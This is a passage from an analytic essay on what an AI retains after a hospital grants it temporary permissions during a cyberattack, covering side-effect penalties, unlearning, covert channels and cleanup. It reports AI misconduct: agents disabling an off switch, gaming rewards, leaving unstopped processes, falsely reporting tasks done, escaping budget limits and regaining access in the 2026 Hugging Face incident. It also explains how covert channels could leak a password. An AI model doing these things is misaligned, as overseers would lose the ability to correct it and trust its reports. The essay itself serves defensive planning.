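where $\mathcal R$ is the set of auxiliary goals. They scale this penalty and subtract it from the reward for the agent's real task.

Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies when the agent becomes more able as well as when it becomes less able. Turner and colleagues explain why this matters with the example of an agent that expects its operators to shut it down. Disabling the off switch would let the agent achieve more than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. In a small grid world test, the agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while a version penalized only for losses disabled it.

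Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in a general form:

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

Relative reachability uses $f(d)=\max(d,0)$, which counts losses, and attainable utility uses $f(d)=|d|$, which counts any change. A sum of lasting gains over many goals would use $f(d)=\max(-d,0)$, which counts only increases. The side-effect measures are penalties that shape how an agent behaves, whereas an owner would estimate lasting gain to decide what to clean up.

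$V_g$ should also be limited to policies that the agent could choose with the knowledge and skill it has. The original formulas take the best of all possible policies, including one that happens to type the correct pharmacy password at the first attempt. By that standard, the AI could always have logged in, and learning the password would add nothing.

### Which goals count

The average lasting gain over the three hospital goals is 0.41. If the hospital adds 97 goals that the grant did not affect, the average drops to about 0.01, although the AI can change prescriptions just as easily. An average over all goals can therefore hide the gains that matter. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps using human feedback to find the weights. A hospital could also look at each serious goal separately.

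Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent in their grid worlds avoid side effects. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to achieve one goal correlates with its ability to achieve others. This is plausible in a small grid, where pushing a crate into a corner gets in the way of many goals. But a pharmacy password helps only with goals that involve the pharmacy, and five random goals could easily include none of those, so the hospital may still have to think of the right ones.

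The hospital therefore has to choose the goals, and it may overlook one. It can reduce this risk by including intermediate goals that many harmful plans depend on, such as logging in to any system the AI has no permission to use.

The time allowed also matters. A one-week limit would miss an account that the AI had set to become active in ten days. Turner and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale. Their agent had two steps to disable the off switch, but one version of the penalty measured effects only one step ahead. After one step of doing nothing, the agent was still running, so disabling the switch appeared to change very little, and the agent disabled it. When the penalty compared both possibilities further into the future, the agent left the switch alone.

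### If the attack would have destroyed the network

So far, the comparison has assumed that the staff would have stopped the attack. Suppose instead that, without the grant, the intruder would have destroyed the network. The AI could then not have changed a prescription or read a security alert. Reading alerts is part of its normal job. With the grant, it can still read them after the attack with a probability of, say, 0.99, compared with zero without the grant. The lasting gain for reading alerts is therefore 0.99, larger than the 0.95 for changing a prescription. The measure counts the survival of the hospital's network as a gain for the AI.

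Researchers studying side effects ran into this problem in an example with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. Suppose the agent is penalized for differences from a baseline world in which it never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues, some agents with this baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, the hospital could cancel most of the AI's lasting gain by destroying its own network.

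One alternative is to compare the AI with itself just before the attack. This avoids the problem of the destroyed network, but it attributes every later change to the grant. Krakovna and colleagues tested this kind of baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a customer was about to eat a dish from a conveyor belt. With either of their two main measures, the agent took the dish away, because an eaten dish would be a change from the starting state. Similarly, if the hospital AI's provider released a better version of the model at hour three, this baseline would count the improvement as a gain from the grant.

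Both teams prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing always means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. A defending AI is in a similar position throughout an attack. If the intruder is about to publish the pharmacy password, the AI would have learned it anyway, so reading it would count as no gain under the stepwise baseline.

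For deciding what to clean up, it seems better to imagine that people carried out the same defence. The staff hold the five permissions for six hours and do what the AI did, while the AI keeps its usual permissions. The network survives in both cases. The AI's lasting gain is then zero for reading alerts and 0.93 for changing a prescription. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, which is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. The hospital's staff might have been too slow to save the network, but this doesn't affect the comparison, which is meant to isolate what the AI gained from holding the permissions itself.

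To judge whether the hospital was right to make the grant, we should instead compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, which is the destruction of the network. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a common definition of harm, by which a decision harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. By this definition, the grant did not harm the hospital, though the hospital still has to change a password.

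### Copies and successors

Suppose the AI that held the permissions stops running at hour six. Its own lasting gain is zero, because it can no longer do anything. But it may have left notes that a new copy or next year's model could read. The measure therefore has to include copies and successors. Otherwise, an owner could reduce any measured lasting gain to zero by restarting the program.

Any measure of what an AI gained from a grant also has to consider its copies together. If one copy knows the first half of the pharmacy password and another knows the second half, neither can log in alone, so their separate gains add up to zero. But they could log in by sharing what they know. Assuming that copies cooperate perfectly is cautious, like Bishop and Snyder's assumption about users, and it will overstate the gain if the copies can't communicate.

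A successor may also be better at everything simply because it is a newer model, and that improvement doesn't come from the grant. The proper comparison is between the new model with the old AI's notes and the same model without them.

### Can anyone observe it?

Nobody can observe the world in which the hospital never made the grant, but experiments can approximate part of it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that take the record of an agent's run, remove one event, run the agent again from that point and compare the results:

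$$\Delta U(e_i)=U(\tau)-U(\tau[e_i\rightarrow\varnothing])$$

where *τ* is the original run, $e_i$ is the event and *U* measures success. The hospital could remove the grant in this way and replay the attack, but the intruder might then behave differently. A more controlled experiment would start after the attack. The hospital would build a replica of its network, put in one copy of the AI with its memories of the six hours and another without them, and give both the same goals many times.

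Such an experiment measures what the AI does, which may be less than what it can do. A model that refuses to break into the pharmacy system, or hides its ability to, will fail with or without the password. The measured gain would then be zero, even though somebody who got past the refusal could use the password at once. So a large difference between the copies is good evidence of a lasting gain, but no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

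One could also measure the AI's general influence, without choosing goals. Researchers call this influence empowerment, and it depends on how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens later. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates it from records of agents' behaviour. An increase after a grant ended could be a useful warning. However, the estimate averages over the situations the agent gets into, so a password it never uses would hardly affect the result. Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can also stay the same when an agent loses one option and gains another, so an AI that lost its access to the laboratory system but learned the pharmacy password might appear unchanged. Turner and colleagues add that the result depends too much on how one represents the agent's actions.

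An exact calculation is not feasible either. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states in their grid worlds, which they say is intractable in anything more complex. For a whole hospital, the practical approach is to go through the records of what the AI read, created, changed and sent, and work out what each item would still let the AI do.

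## Information learned and data copied

The hospital's log shows that the AI read the pharmacy password at hour two. The hospital needs to know where the password went after that so it can decide what to do. A language model works from its context, the text it processes, which includes its instructions, its own earlier output and whatever its tools return. Its weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay the same while it works. The password therefore starts out in the context, and it ends up elsewhere only if the AI, the software around it or a person copies it.

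### Where the information can be

| Place | What deletion requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | Ending the session and discarding any saved copy of it | Confirm that the next session starts from a known text |
| Memory files (notes the agent keeps between sessions) | Deleting the note and every summary or search-index entry made from it | Search the files, then question a new session in several ways |
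| Logs and caches | Purging them at the hospital and, if the model runs elsewhere, at its provider | Search the hospital's own logs, and get an audit or a promise for the provider's |
| Other agents | Doing the same for each agent that received the information | Follow the record of messages |
| Outside copies | The cooperation of whoever holds them | No reliable check |
| Model weights, if somebody trains on records of the session | Going back to earlier weights, or retraining without the records | Retrain on related facts and see whether the deleted ones come back |

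Searching for the exact password finds only exact copies. If the AI noted that the pharmacy login is the ward's name followed by the year, the search misses that note, and the next session can still log in. The hospital could also plant a decoy password that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. An alarm would prove that a copy had survived, but without one the hospital still couldn't rule out a copy, because whoever has it may not have used it yet.

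### Discarding the AI and starting again

The hospital can ask a human administrator to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it can't make her forget a password. It can return an AI to its state before the attack, provided the weights haven't changed, by ending the session, discarding the context and starting a new instance from the same weights file. The new instance is the model that the hospital tested before the attack, and it has never received the password. The hospital can confirm that the file is the same by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from a file's contents. If any part of the file had changed, its checksum would almost certainly be different.

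The ability to reset an AI is the best argument for giving temporary access to an AI instead of a person. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that deletion takes no effort in a system where nothing persists. After a reset, the AI is as likely to change a prescription as it would have been if it had never had access.

The weights do have to stay fixed, however. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, note that this is typical of deployed models, but Ding and colleagues describe experimental agents that write lessons into small sets of extra weights during a task. The hospital also has to reset every copy of the AI, and keep the new instance away from the old one's notes and logs. (Restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint, instead of starting afresh, has hazards of its own, because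 the agent may repeat actions it has already taken.)

Most importantly, information from the session must not have been copied elsewhere. If the AI pasted the password into a repair ticket at hour three, a new instance that reads the ticket at hour eight gets the password.

A reset also erases information the hospital wants to keep. The AI may have worked out how the intruder got in, and its context may be the only complete account of what it read. The hospital should save both before the reset. The account of what the AI read should preferably list each secret's name but not its value, since otherwise the cleanup log becomes another copy of the passwords.

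### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data with a guarantee that the program can't pass the data to anyone else, including the program's author.

Lampson listed ways a program could leak the data it was given. It might store the data and return it the next time its author ran the program. It might write the data to a file or send it in a message. If the program charges for its services, it might encode the data in the bill. It might also lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program monitors, or make the whole computer run slower and faster. Lampson called routes like the last one covert channels, which Miller and Shapiro later set aside.

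Lampson's first condition for confinement is that the program must not be able to keep anything from one use to the next. A reset meets that condition. The simplest way to meet the rest is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, but Lampson considered this impractical for most purposes. He proposed instead letting a confined program call others that are trustworthy or confined themselves, and having the customer control what goes out through channels like the bill.

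The hospital's AI is far from isolated, since all its temporary permissions except reading affect something outside the session. Even an honest AI will send information out in the course of its work, for example by describing the network to the scanner supplier, who needs the description to help. A dishonest AI would also have many covert channels. A random 12-character password drawn from 64 possible symbols contains 72 bits, so the AI could convey it by choosing, 72 times, which of two machines to scan first, and nobody who read the scan log would notice anything odd.

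One compromise is to split the work between two instances. The first reads the logs and secrets, has no other permissions, and can only return a list of accounts that need new passwords. The second acts on the list and never sees a password. The hospital can then discard the first instance with some confidence that what it learned is gone. The list could still carry secrets to the second instance, but a fixed format and a quick check by a person limit how much.

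### Deleting what an agent has stored

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that they don't have to relearn the hospital's network every morning. These notes make information much harder to delete. According to Ding and colleagues, a fact that a user wants an agent to forget may already exist in raw logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and saved procedures. It may also exist as an embedding, a list of numbers that a search system uses to find text by its meaning. Deleting the note alone does not delete these other copies.

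Some systems give old memories less weight instead of deleting them, so they come up less often, but the right question can still bring them back. Others let the user delete a visible memory but keep the summaries made from it. Ding and colleagues also mention a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that tests whether a change to one memory reaches the entries that depend on it. On two of its tasks, current systems scored 3% and 1%.

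Researchers have given this problem little attention. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they deal with. Retrieval comes up in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting in only 66. Just 27 include any form of rollback, meaning undoing the effects of a bad record, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. Because these figures count publications rather than products, a hospital can't use them to judge whether its vendor's delete button works, but they do suggest that the vendor had little research to build on.

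The most promising method in the survey withdraws everything derived from a deleted record and restores an item only after checking that it no longer depends on that record. This is much like System R's rule for cascading revocation and has the same weakness, because both require tracking what each item was derived from. An agent that condenses forty log entries into one paragraph usually doesn't track this.

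Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 683 papers up to October 2026, likewise found little evidence on repairing whatever was derived from a bad record. They point out that proving recovery is harder than proving an attack, which requires only one path that works. A hospital that claims its AI has forgotten the password has to rule out every place the password could come back from.

### Once the information is in the weights

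Suppose the provider later trains its model on records of the six hours, perhaps to make it better at defending hospitals. A reset no longer helps, because every new instance starts with whatever the training put into the weights. The provider can go back to the earlier weights if it kept them, but it loses any other training done since. The alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove particular information without retraining the model from scratch.

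Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed a test of whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *θ* be the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer only if

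$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This means that nobody could tell from the new weights which answer the old ones contained.

Since nobody can calculate this for a large model, Deeb and Roger used a substitute. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another and divided them into a large set, T, and a small set, V. They applied unlearning to both sets, then retrained the model on T only. The model can't learn the facts in V from those in T, so if it could answer questions about V again, the information must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

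Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. When tested on facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models were, after retraining, at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. To confirm that retraining can reveal hidden facts, the researchers also built a model that certainly contained some. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the birthdays by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

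One of their results was more encouraging. It is also the closest to the hospital's case, because training on session records would come after the original training. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on random birthdays and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so hardly anything was left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. But this experiment used only one set of isolated facts, and with the third method, retraining recovered most of the accuracy.

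A model's behaviour alone can't show whether unlearning has worked. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly the same. When both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Similarly, a hospital that asks a model for the pharmacy password a thousand times and never gets it can't conclude that the password is gone from the model's weights.

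Lee and colleagues had more success with distillation, which trains a new model from random weights to imitate one that has undergone unlearning. The new model acquires the visible behaviour without the hidden ability. To reduce the computing needed, they also tried damaging the old weights with random noise and then repairing them through imitation. At its strongest setting, this method resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% as much computing. Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks, and that would still be a lot of computing to remove one hospital's records.

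### The best recent results

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why retraining undoes unlearning so easily. When a model processes a set of facts, most of the variation in its internal activity lies along a few dominant directions that many facts share. Many minor directions account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and retraining on any similar facts changes them back. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change along direction *k* that retraining reverses is approximately

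$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If the variance is large, this gets close to 1 after a few steps. If it is small, retraining has hardly any effect in the same time.

Their method therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation, so that unlearning acts on the minor ones. They ran Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares RMU, one of the 2024 methods, with the new method combined with two other recent techniques.

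| Facts | Accuracy before unlearning | RMU, after retraining | New combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

Guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so by this test the new combination removed most of the knowledge. Using it on the cybersecurity facts barely lowered the model's general-knowledge score, from 65.1 to 64.7, whereas RMU lowered it to 52.8. The 2024 conclusion that unlearning mostly hides facts no longer holds for the best methods.

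It is still not a guarantee, because the main experiments cover only retraining and there are other ways to get at hidden knowledge. Xiao and colleagues warn against relying on unlearning as a complete safeguard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on earlier methods that changes a model's internal activity but not its weights. The attack brought a biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The retraining test also needs separate facts, and Deeb and Roger say it can't easily cover a skill such as programming. If training on the session made the model better at finding unguarded backup servers in general, nobody has a good way to check that unlearning removed the improvement.

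### Filtering the records before training

The provider could instead remove passwords, names and other sensitive details from the records before it trains on them. This works best for details, such as a random password, that appear in only one place and can't be inferred from anything else.

Other facts can survive the filter because a model can work them out. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could still identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it. The effect was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated patterns. Even so, a provider could delete every sentence about the backup server's missing alarm and leave records in which every other machine raises alerts, from which a model might infer that the alarm is missing.

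Information can also pass through seemingly unrelated data. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes developed the same obsession. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition of that result, and cites later work in which abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) also passed between models. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits can also pass through code and written reasoning, which make up most of a defending AI's records.

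In the cat experiment, the obsession came from an instruction in the first model's context, and the hospital AI's temporary knowledge is also in its context. But these experiments transferred general tendencies, not particular strings of characters, so they don't show that the pharmacy password could be transferred the same way.

Even for tendencies, the effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one test, training on numbers raised the chance that a model would name the wolf as its favourite animal from 8.9% to 50.4% when the model had the same standard instructions as during training, but the figure was 12.9% with no instructions.

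With LoRA, a provider can store what a model learns from the hospital's sessions in a separate set of extra weights, then delete that set later and still have the original model. Deleting the set no longer removes everything learned if somebody has already merged it into the original weights or trained another model on the outputs.

### The Everalbum order

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, to delete user data and the models built from it. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about its use of facial recognition, and that it had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, face embeddings from the photos of users who had not expressly consented, and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with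 users' photos or videos.

The order requires the company to delete whatever came from the data along with the data itself, much as revoking a grant in System R also revokes the grants that came from it. Because the company has to delete the whole model, unlearning is unnecessary. But the order could not remove what Everalbum's engineers had learned from building the models, and the FTC relied on the company's sworn statement to confirm the deletion. A similar order against an AI provider would be far more expensive if the provider had mixed one hospital's records into a model that thousands of customers use. That gives the provider a good reason to keep the records out of its training and the hospital a good reason to demand this in the contract.

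### Making the information useless

The hospital can also leave the AI's memory alone and change its own systems, starting with the pharmacy password. Replacing a secret is usually called rotation. After rotation, every copy of the old password stops working, whether it is in a log, a supplier's inbox, the weights of next year's model or a forgotten file that a later model finds.

The hospital should revoke the AI's access to stored secrets before rotating the pharmacy password, because otherwise the AI can read the new one. The AI also issued replacement credentials to the staff during the attack, so it may have those too. The hospital should either replace them again after hour six or have each nurse choose a new password at the next login. If the old password followed a pattern, such as the ward's name and the year, the new one must not follow the same pattern.

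Rotating a key does not protect data that has already been copied. Suppose the AI copied an encrypted backup together with its key. The hospital can encrypt its own backup with a new key, but the old key still opens the copy. The hospital then has to find and delete the copy, or treat everything in the backup as known.

It would be simpler if the AI never saw the secrets. Ding and colleagues describe a broker, a trusted program that stores credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf after checking each request. With a broker, the AI could still log in to the pharmacy system during the attack, but it would have no password to remember at hour seven. It would mostly need the names of the secrets, not their values, to find out which ones the intruder had seen.

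Weaknesses are more expensive to deal with. The AI may have learned that the backup server has no alarm, that the old X-ray controller accepts commands from any machine, and that one technician approves every request within a minute. The hospital can install an alarm in an afternoon and require a second person to approve requests. The controller may need replacing, along with the X-ray machine, and until then the hospital can only move the controller to a separate part of the network. Most of these repairs are worth making anyway, because the intruder may have found the same weaknesses, so it would be unfair to count their whole cost against the decision to give the AI access.

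If the AI read patient records while tracing the intruder, it may know who has HIV and who is being treated for addiction. The hospital can't change these facts, and they don't go out of date as a network layout does. Deletion is the only remedy, and it is hard to prove that it worked, so the hospital should set its strictest access limits on patient records before the attack. These limits are practical because the AI can usually follow an intruder by looking at which files were opened and when, without permission to read their contents.

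## Accounts, keys and processes created under the grant

Suppose the hospital resets the AI at hour six and changes every password it read. The service accounts the AI created during the attack still exist, and the scanning tools still log in with them. If the AI scheduled a scan for three the next morning, the scan will still run. All of this is derived access, and withdrawing the AI's five permissions does not end it.

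### Why they keep working

When the AI created an account for a scanning tool, the hospital's system added an entry to its access rules listing the machines the tool may log in to. Revoking the AI's permission to create accounts doesn't remove that entry. If the AI also chose the account's password, anyone who finds it in the AI's notes can log in as the scanning tool.

A signed token may not need a record. The issuing system writes a short text, such as "scanner 7, administrator, valid until Friday", and signs it with a private key. The tokens the AI already has at hour six will expire. But if the AI copied the private key, it can make new tokens, with any name and any expiry date, until the hospital replaces the key. A service that checks only the signature will accept them.

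Operating systems can also start programs at set times. On Unix systems, a scheduler called cron does this, and its entries are called cron jobs. Each job runs under an account, which may be the scanner's rather than the AI's. The job runs even when the AI is not running, and it stays scheduled if the AI is reset and loses its memory of the job.

Finally, an agent can start a sub-agent to do part of its work. If the sub-agent has its own credential, revoking the first agent's credential doesn't affect the sub-agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got around limits on their computing budgets in a similar way. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent that was running out of budget handed its accumulated work to a new agent that had more, so the project could continue past the first agent's limit.

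Cascading revocation, as in System R, could remove much of this access if the hospital had a single record of who created what, but hospital records are usually scattered. Accounts may be in a central directory, while each machine keeps its own list of scheduled jobs and nobody keeps a list of tokens. A supplier may also have created a login for the AI in the supplier's own system, which the hospital can't inspect.

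### Permissions that produce permissions

The permission to isolate machines is no use to the AI once it ends. The permissions to create accounts and issue credentials are different, because the AI can use them to create further permissions under other names. The power to change access rules, which the hospital did not grant, is broader still. With it, an AI could make itself an administrator, or arrange for the system to restore its permissions five minutes after somebody withdrew them.

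The AI may also create an account that can itself create accounts. The hospital then has to find every account that came from it, directly or indirectly, because any one left active could recreate the rest. Before it starts deleting accounts, the hospital should block the creation of new ones and replace any exposed signing keys. Otherwise, new accounts may appear before it finishes deleting the ones on its list.

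### The safety question

Before granting such a power, an owner would want to know whether it could ever give a particular right to a user or program that shouldn't have it. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) calls this the safety question. It describes a system as a table *M*, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing that can be acted on. The cell *M*[*s*, *o*] lists the rights that the user or program *s* has over the thing *o*.

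A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights, then carries out basic operations, which add or delete a right, a row or a column. The hospital's command for creating a scanner account might be:

> If *M*[AI, scanners] contains "create", add a new row *p* and put "log in" into *M*[*p*, scanners].

Revoking the AI's permission deletes "create" from the AI's row. Row *p* stays as it was.

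A starting table is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands can lead to a table *Q*, and one more command then produces a table *Q′* in which *r* has appeared in a new cell:

$$r\notin M_Q[s,o]\quad\text{and}\quad r\in M_{Q'}[s,o]$$

People often share rights deliberately, so Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman advise leaving trustworthy users out of the table before asking the question. The hospital would leave out the head of security, because otherwise the answer would always be that she could give anyone any right.

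They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses access rules to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape that can grow without limit. Each square of the tape is a row, each symbol is a right, and each step of the computation is a command. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another row. A chosen right appears in a new cell if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system could therefore tell whether any Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible.

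The result is about all possible systems at once. In a particular hospital, a right may never leak, and it may be possible to prove that. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found restricted kinds of system for which an algorithm always works. In one kind, each command does only one basic operation. In another, the commands can't create anything, so the number of possible tables is finite, though it may be far too large to check in practice. Creation alone does not make the question unanswerable. In the model Bishop and Snyder used, users can create new points in the diagram, but the rules for passing rights are simple enough that an algorithm can find the answer quickly.

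The hospital can use this when it designs the grant. The staff could prepare twelve scanner accounts in advance and let the AI switch them on and off, instead of letting it create accounts. A computer can easily check all 2¹², or 4,096, combinations for access the hospital wants to forbid. None of the twelve accounts would have the power to create others, and all of them would switch off at hour six. If the defence needs a thirteenth account, however, a person has to create it during the attack.

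Even a proof of safety would not cover what the AI remembers, and it would be valid only if the software followed its own rules. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got administrator access to an internal server because a flaw made the server issue credentials that it should have refused. An analysis of the intended rules would not have predicted this.

### Processes left behind in an experiment

An agent can leave lasting access behind just by doing what somebody asked. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several AI agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to files, messages and a scheduler. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights.

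A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep checking for recently changed files until it found none. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped, which was reasonable. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor the file in case it went out of date. This time Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete. Neither program had a condition for stopping. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later. It still left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

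In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages. They kept doing so for at least nine days, and Flux created a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their results don't measure how often agents leave processes running. Ash and Flux both used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that newer ones have since overtaken. Software bugs often kept scheduled tasks from starting, and the agents rarely set up such tasks without explicit instructions. Still, nobody in these two tests asked for a permanent process. A hospital's requests during an attack would be much like the researcher's, and a request such as "Keep an eye on this server" doesn't include a time to stop.

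An OpenClaw agent can also leave something behind more simply, by editing a checklist file. By default, the software prompts the agent every 30 minutes to follow that checklist. If the hospital's AI worked this way, an instruction it added at hour five would still reach the new instance after a reset, unless the hospital also restored the file.

The hospital could ask the AI to list everything it created. But in several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted their reports. So the hospital should compare the AI's list with the records of the account system and the schedulers. An account that appears in the records but not on the list deserves particular attention, whether the AI forgot it or left it out on purpose.

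### OpenAI's clean-up in July 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides much more evidence about removal. The agents took their access without being granted it, although OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the evaluation.

The table combines information from OpenAI's technical report and its summary. The server in the first rows is internal and supplied software packages to the agents' test environments. The agents also used it as a message board.

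| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents get administrator access to the server, and one creates a lasting user account there |
| 5 July | Responders discover the account and other changes, revoke the agents' credentials and take the server offline |
| 8 July | With the server rebuilt, agents get back onto the internet by another route and start a new message board |
| 13 July | Agents obtain the key that signs the server's administrator tokens |
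| 19 July | Agents running a different model find key material left on the server and regain administrator access |
| 20 July | Responders remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, end six running workloads and disable 311 repositories used for messages |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a further checkpoint, or saved version, from that family |

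According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server during the first clean-up also wiped the message board, whose importance the clean-up's leaders did not yet understand. Rebuilding has the advantage that it can remove things nobody has found. But the agents were still just as able to build another board. OpenAI notes that the agents who built the second board had been trained while the first one existed, and that training had rewarded improvised communication, which probably made the idea of a board more obvious to them. Part of what survived the rebuild may therefore have been in the model's weights, although a capable model might have had the same idea anyway.

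The events of 19 July show how little a successor may need to regain access, though they came just before the main removals and so don't show that those removals failed. The agents that regained administrator access ran on a different model, in a separate evaluation. In a part of the server that anyone could read, they found a signing key, the material to decrypt it and code for making tokens. As OpenAI points out, agents that can make new administrator credentials don't need to keep a hidden program running. Deleting 22 administrator accounts would have achieved little if the agents could still have used that key.

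The checkpoint is a different kind of leftover, a copy of the model that was still running on computers OpenAI controlled. OpenAI had a strong reason to find every running copy and had been stopping all use of the main model and its derivatives since 25 July, but it found this one six days after staff reported that they had finished. It says the checkpoint had little traffic and doesn't report any harm from it. An organisation with less control over its computers could easily have missed the checkpoint for longer.

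Replacing credentials worked better. The agents had stored copies of some of Hugging Face's credentials in an account on an outside service. By the time OpenAI found the copies on 20 July and warned Hugging Face, the company had already replaced two of the credentials, so those copies no longer worked.

### Why Hugging Face rebuilt so much

Hugging Face initially said that it had removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. Later in July, Rob T. Lee of SANS wrote that the company had rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a machine's software used to set up new machines. Lee was summarising an industry report he had helped write, and he warns readers to discount his enthusiasm accordingly.

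The team rebuilt so much because harmless code looked malicious. The agents had scattered pieces of code from a hacking test across Hugging Face's systems, and much of it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, republished from the technology site The Register, adds that the team rebuilt a system whenever there was any doubt. The agents had also often left behind the keys they used to encrypt files, which made some of the investigation easier but added to the confusion.

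Hugging Face could have examined each suspicious file instead of rebuilding. That takes an expert's time, and mistaking one real rootkit for test code would leave the intruder's access in place. Staff who rebuild a machine don't have to identify each file. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also recommends rebuilding in a press release (2026), because an AI attacker's logs may contain invented steps. Responders who tried to reconstruct the whole attack from such logs might spend days looking for something that never happened.

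Rebuilding is practical only if an organisation has prepared for it. The alliance's page for the *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits mass credential rotation and immutable infrastructure, in which staff replace machines instead of repairing them in place. Hugging Face could recreate many of its machines from images. A hospital could probably do the same with its scanning servers, but it may have no clean image for a fifteen-year-old X-ray controller.

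### Removing 22 accounts and ruling out a 23rd

Responders can remove an account once they know about it, but to show that they have removed every account, they need evidence that no others remain. OpenAI's technical report makes this distinction in places. It says that responders removed "known footholds" and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, but it describes the rebuild of the affected cluster as full.

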